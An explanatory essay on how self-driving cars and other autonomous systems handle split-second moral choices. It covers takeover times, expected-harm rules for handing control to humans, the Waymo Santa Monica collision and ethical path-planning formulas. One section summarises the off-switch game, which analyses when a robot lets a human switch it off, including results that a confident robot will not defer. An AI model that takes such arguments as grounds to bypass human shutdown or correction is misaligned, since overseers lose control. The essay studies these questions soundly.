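# How autonomous systems should handle urgent moral decisions: acting at once, explaining, or handing over to a human

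## Urgent moral decisions and the ways to handle them

Self-driving cars, drones, aircraft and rescue robots sometimes have to act within seconds when every available action puts somebody at risk. Most of the research concerns road vehicles, so this section starts with them.

A self-driving car is travelling through a city at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out from between parked vehicles 12 metres ahead. The only room to swerve is on the side where a cyclist is riding alongside the car. At that speed, the car covers 12 metres in less than 0.9 seconds. If the brakes engage after 0.2 seconds and slow the car at 8 metres per second squared, roughly what a dry road allows, it reaches the pedestrian at about 24 km/h. Swerving while braking might avoid the pedestrian entirely but might also knock down the cyclist. A partial swerve would leave the cyclist less room but give the pedestrian a better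 chance of getting clear.

An urgent moral decision is a choice that distributes harm or risk between people and that someone or something has to make within seconds. Software faces one when whatever it does will determine how much danger each of two people bears, and nobody has time to discuss it. A city deciding how many ambulances to buy also distributes risk, but that decision isn't urgent because the city has months to make it. Braking hard for a cardboard box on an empty road is urgent, but it isn't a moral decision in this sense because the car isn't trading one person's safety against another's.

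### The trolley problem and ordinary risk

The best-known model for such decisions is the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed. A runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Writers on self-driving cars replace the tram with a car and the person who must decide with the car's software. In one example, a child runs into the road in front of a tunnel, and the car must either hit the child or strike the tunnel entrance and kill its own occupant. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, sees two uses for these stories. Researchers can vary the details to see which ones change people's judgements, as large surveys of moral preferences have done, and engineers can test a proposed rule on an extreme case before it goes into a car. For example, under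 the rule "maximise overall safety", a car that had to hit one of two motorcyclists would always choose the one wearing a helmet, which many people would find unfair.

The trolley problem is a poor model of driving, though. The tram has two tracks with a certain outcome on each, but a car can take a continuous range of paths, including a half-swerve, and its software works from estimates. In Goodall's example, the software must decide whether to change lanes when it estimates a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that the blind spot is clear. The philosophers Nyholm and Smids made a similar criticism in 2016. As *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises their argument, real driving unfolds over time and requires managing probabilities, whereas the trolley problem is a sudden choice between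 two known results.

Another objection is that forced choices between victims hardly ever happen. Using American figures for 2009, Goodall (2014) calculated in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* that one vehicle was in a crash for every 160,000 miles driven and one in a fatal crash for every 65 million. Crashes in which a driver could also have chosen who got hurt must be a small fraction of those. *What About Applied Fairness?* (2018) questions why cars should have to consider a problem that human drivers do not think about today. On this view, the best outcome is that the dilemma never arises, which is a reason to put self-driving cars on the road as soon as possible. A car that did try to solve it would also have to estimate people's ages and odds of dying on the spot.

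Most of this seems right as an objection to the tram-style dilemma, but the comparison with human drivers is weak. A person in that last second simply reacts, while the software runs logic that, as Goodall points out, a programmer wrote months or years earlier. The programmer had time to think, and leaving the case out of the program is also a decision. Better engineering will not remove the problem entirely either. A car waiting at a red light with vehicles on every side cannot escape a distracted truck driver coming up from behind, however good its sensors are. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state, meaning that every possible path ends in a collision.

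The more important reply is that routine driving also distributes risk. Somebody chose the speed of 50 km/h in the opening case. At 40 km/h, the same brakes would have stopped the car about two metres short of the pedestrian, and the cyclist would not have been involved. Choices about speed, following distance and lane position all distribute risk, and a fleet repeats them over millions of miles. In an example Goodall takes from a patent, a car in the middle lane of a motorway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. It can lower the total expected harm by keeping farther from the truck and closer to the small car. Over enough miles, drivers of small cars will then have slightly more crashes than truck drivers, without having been asked whether they accept that risk.

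Another patent, awarded to Google, gives an example of such a calculation. A car is stuck behind a truck that hides the traffic light, and it could edge into the next lane for a better view. For each thing that might go wrong, the software multiplies a magnitude (how bad it would be) by a probability. Hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, which gives a penalty of 1. Losing the view from the camera's current position has a magnitude of 10 and a probability of 10%, which also gives a penalty of 1. These numbers are only illustrations. Engineers can measure the probabilities, at least in principle, but choosing the magnitudes is an ethical decision, because someone has to judge how much worse it is to hit a pedestrian than to lose a camera view (here, 10,000 times worse).

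Several later works build on this shift. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) focuses on who bears what risk and warns that manufacturers have an incentive to favour their own passengers at the expense of weaker road users. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) argues that attention to extreme scenarios can obscure choices about following distance and yielding, which cumulatively determine public safety. Some of these choices involve very little danger. For *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), researchers asked experts about a car behind a cyclist on a road with a double yellow line. Those who expected the car to stay behind mostly cited traffic law and safety, and one of them added that the person in the car might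 get frustrated. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) observes that even the amount of risk can depend on whose perspective is considered. For example, a car may cut in front of a slower one in a manoeuvre that is low-risk by its own calculation, while the people in the slower car feel endangered.

The reply succeeds in showing that ordinary driving involves moral choices, but this is slightly different from what trolley-problem researchers wanted to prove. It doesn't show that these choices are urgent, because engineers can set a following distance in advance, with time to consult whomever they like. Urgent decisions are the ones left when those earlier choices have failed to keep people out of each other's way.

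On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The fullest public account is a preliminary report from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The child got out of a car that was queueing near the school and hurried across the road, between that car and the large SUV in front of it. The robotaxi, with nobody aboard, was coming the other way at 17 mph (27 km/h). The limit there was 25 mph, and a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. The robotaxi braked but still hit the child, who reported minor injuries. Five days later, the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into whether the robotaxi had exercised "appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby. The opening document,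 NHTSA (2026), is mostly about what happened before the robotaxi braked.

### Who has to act, and what stopping means

Whether a human should have stepped in depends first on what kind of system is driving. The usual reference is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, the human is the driver and must supervise even when the car steers and brakes. From Level 3, an automated system does all the driving within stated conditions, such as heavy motorway traffic. At Level 3, a person in the vehicle must stay ready to take over on request, and the system must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. At Level 4, the system must drive without relying on that person, still within its stated conditions, and at Level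 5 it must do so without those limits. Waymo describes its cars as Level 4.

These levels assign roles regardless of how people behave, so a driver who stops watching the road at Level 1 is still the driver. At Level 3, the request to take over is for equipment failures and conditions the system cannot handle. Avoiding a collision is part of the driving itself, all of which SAE International assigns to the system from Level 3 upwards. Responding to the pedestrian who steps out 12 metres ahead is therefore the human's task at Level 2 but the system's at Level 3, even though both cars may have somebody in the driver's seat.

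When a trip cannot or should not continue, the vehicle needs to reach what the standard calls a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. At Level 3 the human may have to bring this about, while at Levels 4 and 5 the system must be able to do so alone. The vehicle can stop in the traffic lane with its hazard lights on, or it can reach the shoulder or a parking space. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) found that the term is used both for the state the system can attain given its own limitations and for the state one should expect from it given only the road and the rest of the vehicle. If software can only stop in its lane, doing so beside an empty shoulder satisfies the first meaning but not the second.

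Stopping can also cause harm. A car stopped on a fast road endangers whoever comes up behind it, and municipalities have reported driverless cars that stopped and obstructed traffic and emergency crews. In the opening case, a minimal risk condition doesn't help until the car has travelled the 12 metres.

### Acting at once, deferring and explaining

A system can handle an urgent moral decision in three broad ways. It can act at once, which means carrying out behaviour that people set in advance, without consulting anybody. It can defer, which means passing the decision to a human in the vehicle or at a remote desk. Or it can explain, which means stating what it did and what caused it to do so. Most of this doesn't have to happen within the same nine-tenths of a second, so a designer doesn't have to pick only one.

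Before an emergency, there is time to act, explain and consult a human. Engineers can make the car slow down near schools, and the company can publish how its software weighs a pedestrian against a cyclist. A car that is a minute away from a street full of children could ask a remote operator whether to take another route. Once a pedestrian has stepped in front of the car, it can only act. Goodall thought it might be unrealistic to ask a driver to take control with less than a few seconds to go, and here there is less than one second. Nobody could use an explanation at that moment either. Human help and explanations become useful again afterwards.

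The response in Santa Monica followed this order. The car braked by itself. Then a Waymo employee in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency services and later gave the car directions for moving to the kerb. This was remote assistance, in which a human advises a vehicle that keeps driving itself. Waymo notified the regulator the same day and published its own account, *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the following Wednesday. According to this account, the child came suddenly from behind a tall SUV, and the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge.

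Combining the responses takes preparation, because a system can explain its actions afterwards only from what it recorded. For Goodall, one attraction of explicit risk calculations is that investigators could request them after a crash to trace why the car acted as it did. A human who steps in after the crash can influence only what happens next.

### Assurance, trust and accountability

These responses can be compared by how well they serve at least three goals: assurance, trust and accountability. Assurance means showing beforehand that the system is acceptable, which is now a legal matter in many countries. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulation adopted rules requiring manufacturers to demonstrate that a driverless system poses no unreasonable safety risk, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous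 vehicles* (2026). Trust is people's willingness to rely on the system. It should be calibrated, meaning that it matches how reliable the system is, and any more trust than that is dangerous. Accountability means establishing who must answer for a decision, to whom, and with what consequences.

A design can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose the manufacturer of the car in the opening case has chosen a simple rule: brake as hard as possible and stay in the lane. Assurance is fairly easy, because engineers can run the rule through thousands of simulated crossings and report how often anyone gets hurt. Trust may be harder to earn. People who watch a video of the car hitting a pedestrian without trying to steer may not care that the rule does better on average. Accountability is also difficult, because the rule was written years ago inside a company and the people in the street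 have no obvious person to turn to.

Suppose the manufacturer adds an alarm and a line in the manual that makes the person in the driver's seat responsible once it sounds. It may seem clearer who is accountable, but the change seems only to shift the blame. That person has less than a second to react, so the pedestrian is no safer, and is in more danger if the software eases off the brakes while it waits for the person to take over.

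An explanation can also increase trust without improving safety. A message after the crash saying that the car stayed in its lane to protect the cyclist might reassure the public and help investigators, but it would not change the odds of another crash. If the message did not match what the software had computed, it would give people an unjustified reason to trust the car more and would mislead investigators.

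Waymo defended its car in Santa Monica by saying that it slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph before contact, and that a peer-reviewed model showed a fully attentive human in the same situation would have made contact at about 14 mph, TechSpot reported. This is a strong defence of the car's braking, but it takes the situation as given, including the speed at which the car arrived, which is part of what the regulator is asking about. The draft UN rules set the bar at a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Waymo's comparison addresses competence but leaves open whether a careful driver would have been going 17 mph past that queue of cars.

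In an article about Waymo's disclosure, Semafor recalled that regulators had found discrepancies in General Motors' reporting of an accident involving its self-driving subsidiary, Cruise. The discrepancies contributed to General Motors' decision to shut the project down.

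## How much time there is, and when waiting for a human pays

A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres every second. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, as in the opening case, it needs about 12 metres to stop. If the software hands over to the person in the driver's seat instead, the car keeps moving while that person looks up, works out what is happening and reaches for the wheel or the pedal. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The car travels 38 metres in that time before it begins to brake.

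A request that also explains the problem takes longer. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) timed a computer voice that warned a drone's controller. The voice took 3.2 seconds to say "The drone is flying in strong wind at a very high altitude" and 2.1 seconds to say "Strong wind! High altitude!" The table converts these times into metres of road travelled, using 120 km/h as the motorway speed.

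| What happens | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Braking to a stop | 12 m | 69 m |
| Mean takeover time (2.72 s) | 38 m | 91 m |
| Spoken fragment (2.1 s) | 29 m | 70 m |
| Spoken sentence (3.2 s) | 44 m | 107 m |
| Takeover, then braking | 50 m | 160 m |
| Sentence, takeover, then braking | 94 m | 267 m |

The last row is a worst case because it assumes the person hears the whole sentence before starting to react. The drone researchers did want people to listen first, though, and allowed 10 seconds for the request and another 7 for the response. A car at 50 km/h would travel 236 metres in those 17 seconds.

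Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, while the distance a car travels while waiting for the driver grows only in proportion to it. In town, the car travels three times as far while waiting as it does while braking, compared with about a third farther on the motorway. Waiting therefore adds proportionally most to the stopping distance on the streets where pedestrians and cyclists are.

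### A rule for deferring

Distance alone doesn't settle whether to defer, since a human who makes a much better decision might be worth some delay. A simple rule compares expected harm. Let L_machine be the expected harm if the system acts at once, L_human the expected harm if the person answers in time, and L_late the expected harm if the answer comes too late and nothing has happened in the meantime. Let p be the chance that the person is too late. Deferring pays only if

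p × L_late + (1 − p) × L_human < L_machine

which, as long as a late answer is worse than a timely one, is the same as

p < (L_machine − L_human) / (L_late − L_human).

Suppose an unbraked collision has a harm of 1.0, the machine's own action has an expected harm of 0.3, and a person who answers in time reduces this to 0.1. These numbers are invented and are generous to the person, who does three times as well as the machine. Deferring to the person then reduces expected harm only if p, the probability that they don't answer in time, is below 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. If the person would do no better than the machine, the threshold is zero or less, and waiting never reduces expected harm.

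With 2 seconds to impact, p is far above 0.22. A few very slow people pull up the mean takeover time, so the median is lower. In the 14 studies that reported both, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was 1.123 times the median. Dividing the mean of 2.72 seconds by this factor gives a median near 2.4 seconds, so more than half of drivers would be late. If takeover times follow a log-normal curve (a bell curve with a long tail on the slow side), p is about 0.65. People react faster in urgent situations, where the mean was 2.25 seconds and the median would be about 2.0. That lowers p to about 0.5, but the expected harm of deferring is still 0.55, compared with 0.3 for acting at once. Even if the human never made a mistake, deferring would be better only if p were below 0.3.

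These figures are also optimistic, because takeover time ends when the person first deliberately brakes or steers, and the car still has to stop. A car 2 seconds from impact at 50 km/h is 28 metres away, and it needs 12 metres to brake. The driver therefore has to start braking within about 1.1 seconds to avoid the collision, and on the urgent curve nearly nine in ten drivers would be too late. For p to fall to 0.22, the car would need to be about 3.8 seconds from impact in town and 5 seconds on the motorway. I would treat both as rough lower limits, since people tend to take over more slowly when they have more time.

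Under the rule, all late answers also count the same, which is more accurate for some systems than others. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) compares software players in a video game, where a late decision lowers the score gradually, with a simulated conveyor belt that sorts out defective parts. On the conveyor, delays of up to 380 milliseconds did not worsen the results of a near-perfect controller. From 400 milliseconds, every decision came too late, so every defective part went through and the cost per part rose from 0.03 to 7.52. A braking car falls between the two, because the harm increases with the delay but does so quickly. With 28 metres to go, a driver who starts braking after 1.5 seconds instead of 1.1 hits the pedestrian at 33 km/h, and one who hasn't started after 2 seconds hits at 50 km/h.

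L_human also needs care, because it covers only the people who answer in time, and they may not be typical. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) tested a language model that had to accept or reject simulated laboratory samples. If its answer missed the deadline, the system rejected the sample. With 2.1 seconds allowed, the late answers would have been worth about five times as much as the punctual ones, because the model reasoned longest where reasoning helped most. Multiplying the share of punctual answers by the average value of all answers therefore predicted about twice the benefit that the model delivered. The size of this error can't be applied to drivers, but the error is arithmetical and would arise with people too. If drivers who answer in time have an expected harm of 0.2 instead of 0.1, the threshold for p drops from 0.22 to 0.125.

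Some evidence suggests that hurried people add less to a decision. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, had 316 people solve logic puzzles about prescribing medicine to sick aliens. Those under time pressure relied too heavily on an AI recommendation when they saw it before making up their own minds. If a takeover request displays the car's preferred manoeuvre, a hurried driver might likewise accept it too readily, and the car would then have waited only to have its own choice repeated.

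The system can give drivers more time by asking them to take over earlier. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) propose that it predict how long the particular driver will need and add a buffer, since allowing only the average time leaves slow drivers with too little. They also warn that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. The system cannot ask early when a hazard appears suddenly, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road.

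### Braking while asking

Deferral looks bad at 2 seconds mainly because the rule assumes the car does nothing while it waits. A designer can instead have the car start its own manoeuvre while it asks. If the person is late, the car finishes the manoeuvre, and L_late falls from 1.0 to about 0.3. Then p × 0.3 + (1 − p) × 0.1 is below 0.3 for any p below 1, so asking helps whenever the person might answer in time.

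Slowing down also gives a human more time to answer. If a car 28 metres from a pedestrian brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, it reaches the pedestrian after 2.9 seconds instead of 2. Braking hard from the start, however, would have stopped it well short, with no need to ask a human. In the opening case, hard braking can't stop the car in time, but it extends the time to impact from just under 0.9 seconds to about 1.1. Asking while braking is therefore most useful for problems that develop over several seconds, such as an obstacle that the software detects but can't identify.

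*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes an older model of the same idea, used in software assistants that handled everyday decisions for a research group, such as whether a user would make it to a meeting on time. An early version made one rigid choice, either to decide alone or to hand over and wait, and it failed badly when people didn't reply. The later version planned a sequence of steps, such as trying to decide, telling the others that the meeting would start late, and then asking the user. Announcing a delay inconvenienced people but allowed more time for a better decision. A car can also gain time by slowing down, which inconveniences the traffic behind, but it can't delay a collision for as long as an assistant can delay a meeting.

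Asking a human can increase the expected harm if a late response can spoil the car's manoeuvre. Suppose p is 0.65, and let q be the chance that a person who is too late to help grabs the controls and causes the full collision, for example by steering back towards the pedestrian. The expected harm is then 0.65 × [(1 − q) × 0.3 + q × 1.0] + 0.35 × 0.1. This exceeds 0.3, the harm if the car acts without asking, when q is above about 15%.

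It would take data to know whether startled drivers interfere that often, but a laboratory result suggests that the risk is real. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) had people classify signals with the help of an automatic classifier. Participants who were poor at the task and had a much better classifier relied on it less than they should have. A designer could let the person add braking but not cancel it until the danger has passed. But then a person who correctly sees that the car is braking for a plastic bag can't cancel the braking.

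*Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) works out when a human should try to take control from a machine if the attempt might fail. In its model, a failed attempt leaves the machine in charge, as in a car that keeps braking. The attempt still takes attention or adds risk, which the model counts as a cost. Trying is worthwhile only if the benefit of human control, multiplied by the chance of success, is at least this cost. With a benefit of 0.2 and a cost of 0.05, the attempt has to succeed at least a quarter of the time. The model is less realistic about handovers that the machine requests. If the human agrees, control passes for certain at the next time step, so the model doesn't allow for the 2.72 seconds that a distracted person needs.

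### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small model of a robot, a human and an off switch to analyse why a machine that has already worked out the best action should still ask a human.

The robot has a plan whose value to the human, U, may be positive or negative. The robot knows only how likely each value of U is. It can carry out the plan at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the plan and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off.

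Suppose a robot's plan has an 80% chance of being worth +10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. If the robot waits and the human knows what the plan is worth, the human allows it in the good case and stops it in the bad one, so waiting is worth 8 on average. The gain of 4 is the average loss that the human prevents. If the robot were certain that the plan was worth +10, waiting would gain nothing.

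Now let the human make the wrong choice with probability e. Waiting is worth 8 − 12e, which beats acting at once only if e is below one third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version for the case where the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is

σ² × (how strongly the human's choice responds to U) − |μ| × (the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess).

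The left-hand term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the human's competence. The right-hand term is what the robot would lose if it were switched off at random. Deferring has value only if the left-hand term is larger, so the robot must be uncertain and the human reasonably competent. The paper gives the example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where deferring has no value. The car is certain enough about what to do and the toddler isn't competent to judge, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

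Designers can make a robot too unsure of itself. If it is more uncertain than its evidence warrants, it asks for permission when it should get on with the job. In the simulations, this excess uncertainty reduced the robot's value to the human, and reduced it more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Other researchers have relaxed the assumptions about the human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and any kind of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that a robot without uncertainty will not defer to an imperfectly rational human. It leaves exchanges of more than one step for future work.

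The original game leaves out time. It assumes that waiting does no harm, that the human always answers, and that switching off is harmless. None of this holds for a car at 50 km/h, which travels another 14 metres for every second it waits. Suppose that, in the example, the answer comes too late with probability p, and a late answer means a loss of 20. Waiting is then worth 8 × (1 − p) − 20p, which beats acting at once only if p is below one seventh. So waiting can be the worse choice even when the machine is uncertain and the human's judgement is perfect.

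### Learning to defer

The off-switch game explains why a machine might defer to a human, but an engineer also needs a way to pick out the cases in which it should. Learning to defer is a method for training software to pick out these cases. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020.

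The training data contain past cases, the correct answers, and what human experts answered. The software simultaneously learns how to answer and when to pass a case to a human. If it keeps a case, it receives a penalty for its own errors. If it passes the case on, it receives a penalty for the human's errors plus one for the human's time. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) states that asking an expert is therefore worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the penalty for the expert's time.

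This differs from deferring whenever the software is unsure. In thick fog, the camera and the driver may both be nearly blind, and then deferring gains nothing even though the software's confidence is low. A police officer waving traffic through a red light is a better case to hand to the driver, because most people understand the gesture at once. Training the two parts together also lets the software specialize in the cases it will have to handle itself.

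The original formulations set a fixed penalty for asking an expert. Saketos and colleagues make the penalty depend on how many cases are waiting for the expert. Their system defers when the software's expected accuracy is below 1 minus the ratio of the deferral penalty to the error penalty. If the error penalty is 1 and the deferral penalty is 0.2, it hands over cases where its expected accuracy is below 80%. If a long queue raises the deferral penalty to 0.6, it hands over only cases below 40%, and if the queue is full it hands over none. Saketos and colleagues tested this on mathematical and medical questions, and taking the queue into account mattered most when the experts were overloaded.

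Their system learns whether it was right only when it asks a human, so if it becomes overconfident about some kind of case, it stops asking and gets no feedback to correct it. Vehicles would have the same problem. The remedy is to assume the worst plausible accuracy until there is enough evidence, which means asking more at the start.

Two of their assumptions don't suit an emergency: that the experts are always right, and that each round of waiting carries the same penalty, with no deadline after which the answer is useless. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a more forgiving delay, in which a human is available only some of the time but the agent has other work to do while it waits. An answer that arrives before that work is finished carries no extra penalty. This fits the car that is still a minute away from a street full of children. It can ask a human and keep driving, and waiting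 becomes a problem only if it reaches the turning without an answer.

When requests queue up under a hard deadline, most answers can arrive too late. In one of Barazandeh and colleagues' experiments, a single processor ran a language model whose answers were due within 45 seconds. When the number of simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 56, the share of reasoned answers that arrived in time fell from 79.2% to 1.4%, even though the processor was producing three times as much text. Remote operators are not processors, but one who serves many vehicles could have the same problem when a storm or a power cut makes them all call at once, and network delay adds to the wait.

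### Sure of the facts, unsure of the values

A machine may be uncertain about what is in front of it or about what matters. Philosophers call the second kind moral uncertainty, which means not knowing which values are right or how much weight each should get. Either kind can exist without the other. Sensors can measure how far away a pedestrian is, and crash records can show how often an impact at 24 km/h causes serious injury, but no instrument measures how much a cyclist's injury should count against a pedestrian's. The magnitudes in Google's traffic-light patent were weights of this kind.

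Suppose the software has correctly estimated that staying in the lane carries a 30% chance of seriously injuring the pedestrian, and that swerving carries a 20% chance of seriously injuring the cyclist. If all injuries count equally, the car should swerve. But the cyclist was in no danger until the car turned towards them, and on some moral views this makes the injury worse. If it counts double, swerving scores 0.4 against 0.3 for staying in the lane, so the car should stay. Better cameras would not settle how much the cyclist's injury should count, because the risk estimates are already correct.

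This looks like a good reason to ask a human, and in the off-switch game it is one, since the robot there is unsure of exactly what the human wants. The benefit can be small, though. Suppose the software gives each of the two views a 50% chance. Swerving then scores 0.3 on average, the same as staying, so it has no idea what to do. A human who knew the right view would swerve in one case and stay in the other, for an average of 0.25. Perfect moral advice is worth only 0.05 here, and if a late answer means harm of 1.0, asking pays only when p is below about 7%. (The sum also assumes that one can measure harm on the same scale under both views, which some philosophers dispute.)

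The gain is so small because moral uncertainty is greatest when the options are nearly tied, and then the wrong choice is only slightly worse by either standard. The gain would be larger if an option were a grave wrong under one of the views. Even then, people don't have to wait for the emergency to decide the moral question. A person can help tell whether an object is a child or a plastic bag only when it appears, but how much to count harm to bystanders is the same question for every car in the fleet, and people can argue about it for months beforehand. They won't foresee every combination of circumstances, but they can settle far more than a driver can in 2 seconds.

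It also matters which human the system asks. In the off-switch game, the robot serves one person, whose preferences define what is good. On a street, the driver is only one of the people at risk and may prefer to protect themselves. The pedestrian and the cyclist have at least as much at stake, but only the driver gets the takeover request.

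## Acting at once on rules set in advance

People can set moral rules for an autonomous vehicle before anyone is in danger, so that it doesn't spend time deliberating in an emergency. But they must write the rules without knowing who will be in the road, and the software must apply them to estimates of the situation that may be wrong.

### One planning cycle

Driving software runs in a loop, several times a second. It detects the people and objects around the car, predicts where each will go, and generates a set of paths that the car could physically follow. For each path, it estimates how likely the car is to hit each person and how badly the collision would hurt them. It then scores the paths, starts to follow the best one, and begins again with new measurements. If a pedestrian stops halfway across the road, the software can change the plan on the next pass.

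Much of the later work on the ethics of this loop starts from the planner in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2023). The planner uses a neural network to predict each road user's most likely route and a bell-shaped spread of possible positions around it. It then calculates the probability of a collision from this spread and the car's own planned position.

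To estimate harm, the researchers fitted a curve to American crash records. It gives the chance of a serious injury, from 0 to 1, based mainly on how much the collision would change a person's speed. If a 1,500 kg car hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by just over 2 km/h. The planner multiplies harm by the probability of a collision to get the risk to each person at each moment, then takes the highest value along the path.

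The researchers also made moral choices about what to leave out. They excluded age, gender and quality of life, ignored damage to property, and declined to rank death against a lifelong disabling injury. Leaving out age makes the estimates less accurate, because the same impact is more likely to kill an 80-year-old than a 20-year-old.

The planner checks each path against a maximum acceptable risk before scoring any of them. If overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed that limit, the car stays behind them. While at least one path passes this and the other checks, the planner weighs risk against journey time and comfort. If no path passes, as would happen in most urgent moral decisions, it compares the remaining paths on risk alone.

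### Scoring two paths

The planner calculates the risk part of a path's score as

w_B × average risk + w_E × average gap in risk + w_M × (greatest harm)^γ − w_B × discount for responsibility

and prefers the path with the lowest result. Each w is a weight that somebody has to choose. The average risk covers all the road users that the car has detected, so minimising it also minimises the total. The average gap compares every pair of people and penalises paths that load the risk onto a few of them. The greatest harm is the worst injury that the path could cause to anyone, however unlikely. Its exponent γ is at least 1, and raising it makes this term smaller. The discount makes the risk to some people count for less because they helped to create the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule.

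Suppose a self-driving car with no passengers has only two paths left. Path A exposes one pedestrian to a risk of 0.06. Path B poses no risk to her but exposes three other people to risks of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.02. Path A also carries a 20% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.3, while the worst collision on path B has a 5% chance and a harm of 0.6.

| Measure | Path A | Path B | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|
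| Total risk | 0.06 | 0.07 | A |
| Average risk over the four people | 0.015 | 0.0175 | A |
| Highest risk to any one person | 0.06 | 0.03 | B |
| Average gap between two people | 0.03 | 0.015 | B |
| Greatest possible harm | 0.3 | 0.6 | A |

A system that minimises total risk takes path A, while one that protects the person at greatest risk takes path B. If a fleet met this choice 10,000 times, path A would lead to about 600 serious injuries and path B to about 700. Anyone who prefers path B therefore has to justify about 100 more serious injuries. The usual justification is that path A is unfair because it exposes one person to twice the highest risk anyone faces on path B.

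A defender of path A can reply that nobody knows beforehand which of the four people they will be. Someone with an equal chance of being each of them has a risk of 0.015 if the car takes path A and 0.0175 if it takes path B, so even a selfish person would choose A. This is a good reply as long as people take turns being in each position. If the person on path A is usually on foot and the three on path B are usually in cars, people who walk everywhere will keep bearing the extra risk and seldom benefit from it.

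The published formula protects the worst-off person in another sense, because its harm term ignores probability. On that measure, path A is better. With every weight and γ set to 1, and nobody to blame, path A scores 0.345 and path B about 0.63. Nearly all of both scores comes from the harm term, but raising γ reduces that term's influence. The planner still takes path A at γ = 8 but switches to path B at γ = 9. The choice of γ therefore determines who bears the risk, though an engineer might treat it as a technical setting.

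The discount for responsibility can also change the result. Suppose the person with a risk of 0.03 on path B walked out against a red light, and the planner discounts half of that risk. Path B's total then falls to 0.055, so it wins on total risk as well. Geisslinger and colleagues hope such a discount will discourage people from stepping in front of cars they know will stop. They concede that software can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life. Without an exception, the rule could also count against a small child who ran into the road.

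Even when the values are settled, the risk estimates can be too rough to apply them. Path A has the lower total risk only if the pedestrian's risk is below 0.07, so underestimating that risk by 0.01 is enough to cancel path A's advantage. The comparison of highest risks is less sensitive to error, because somebody's risk on path B would have to double before the result changed.

The researchers tested the ethical planner, with equal weights, in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. They compared it with a selfish planner that considered only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, those to pedestrians and cyclists were much lower with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, and those to the car were similar. In the simulated accidents, harm to other road users was about the same with both, though there were few accidents to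 compare. The researchers did not test the discount for responsibility because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

### Later ways of scoring a path

Some later work improves the estimates. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) modifies the Munich planner and refines the network that predicts where other road users will go. Better predictions would help with a choice as close as 0.06 against 0.07, but they can't determine the weights, which Geisslinger and colleagues left for society to decide.

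Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, tried to find out which considerations should have a weight at all. They use an ethical goal function, a formula that gives every possible outcome a score:

score = w_1 × u_1(A_1) + w_2 × u_2(A_2) + …

Each A is a moral consideration, such as physical harm or obeying the law. Each u turns a consideration into a number, and each w is the weight given to that consideration. One hundred people on a university campus looked at drawings of traffic situations and rated the relevance of each consideration from 1 to 5. Some situations were critical (serious harm was likely), and others were ordinary.

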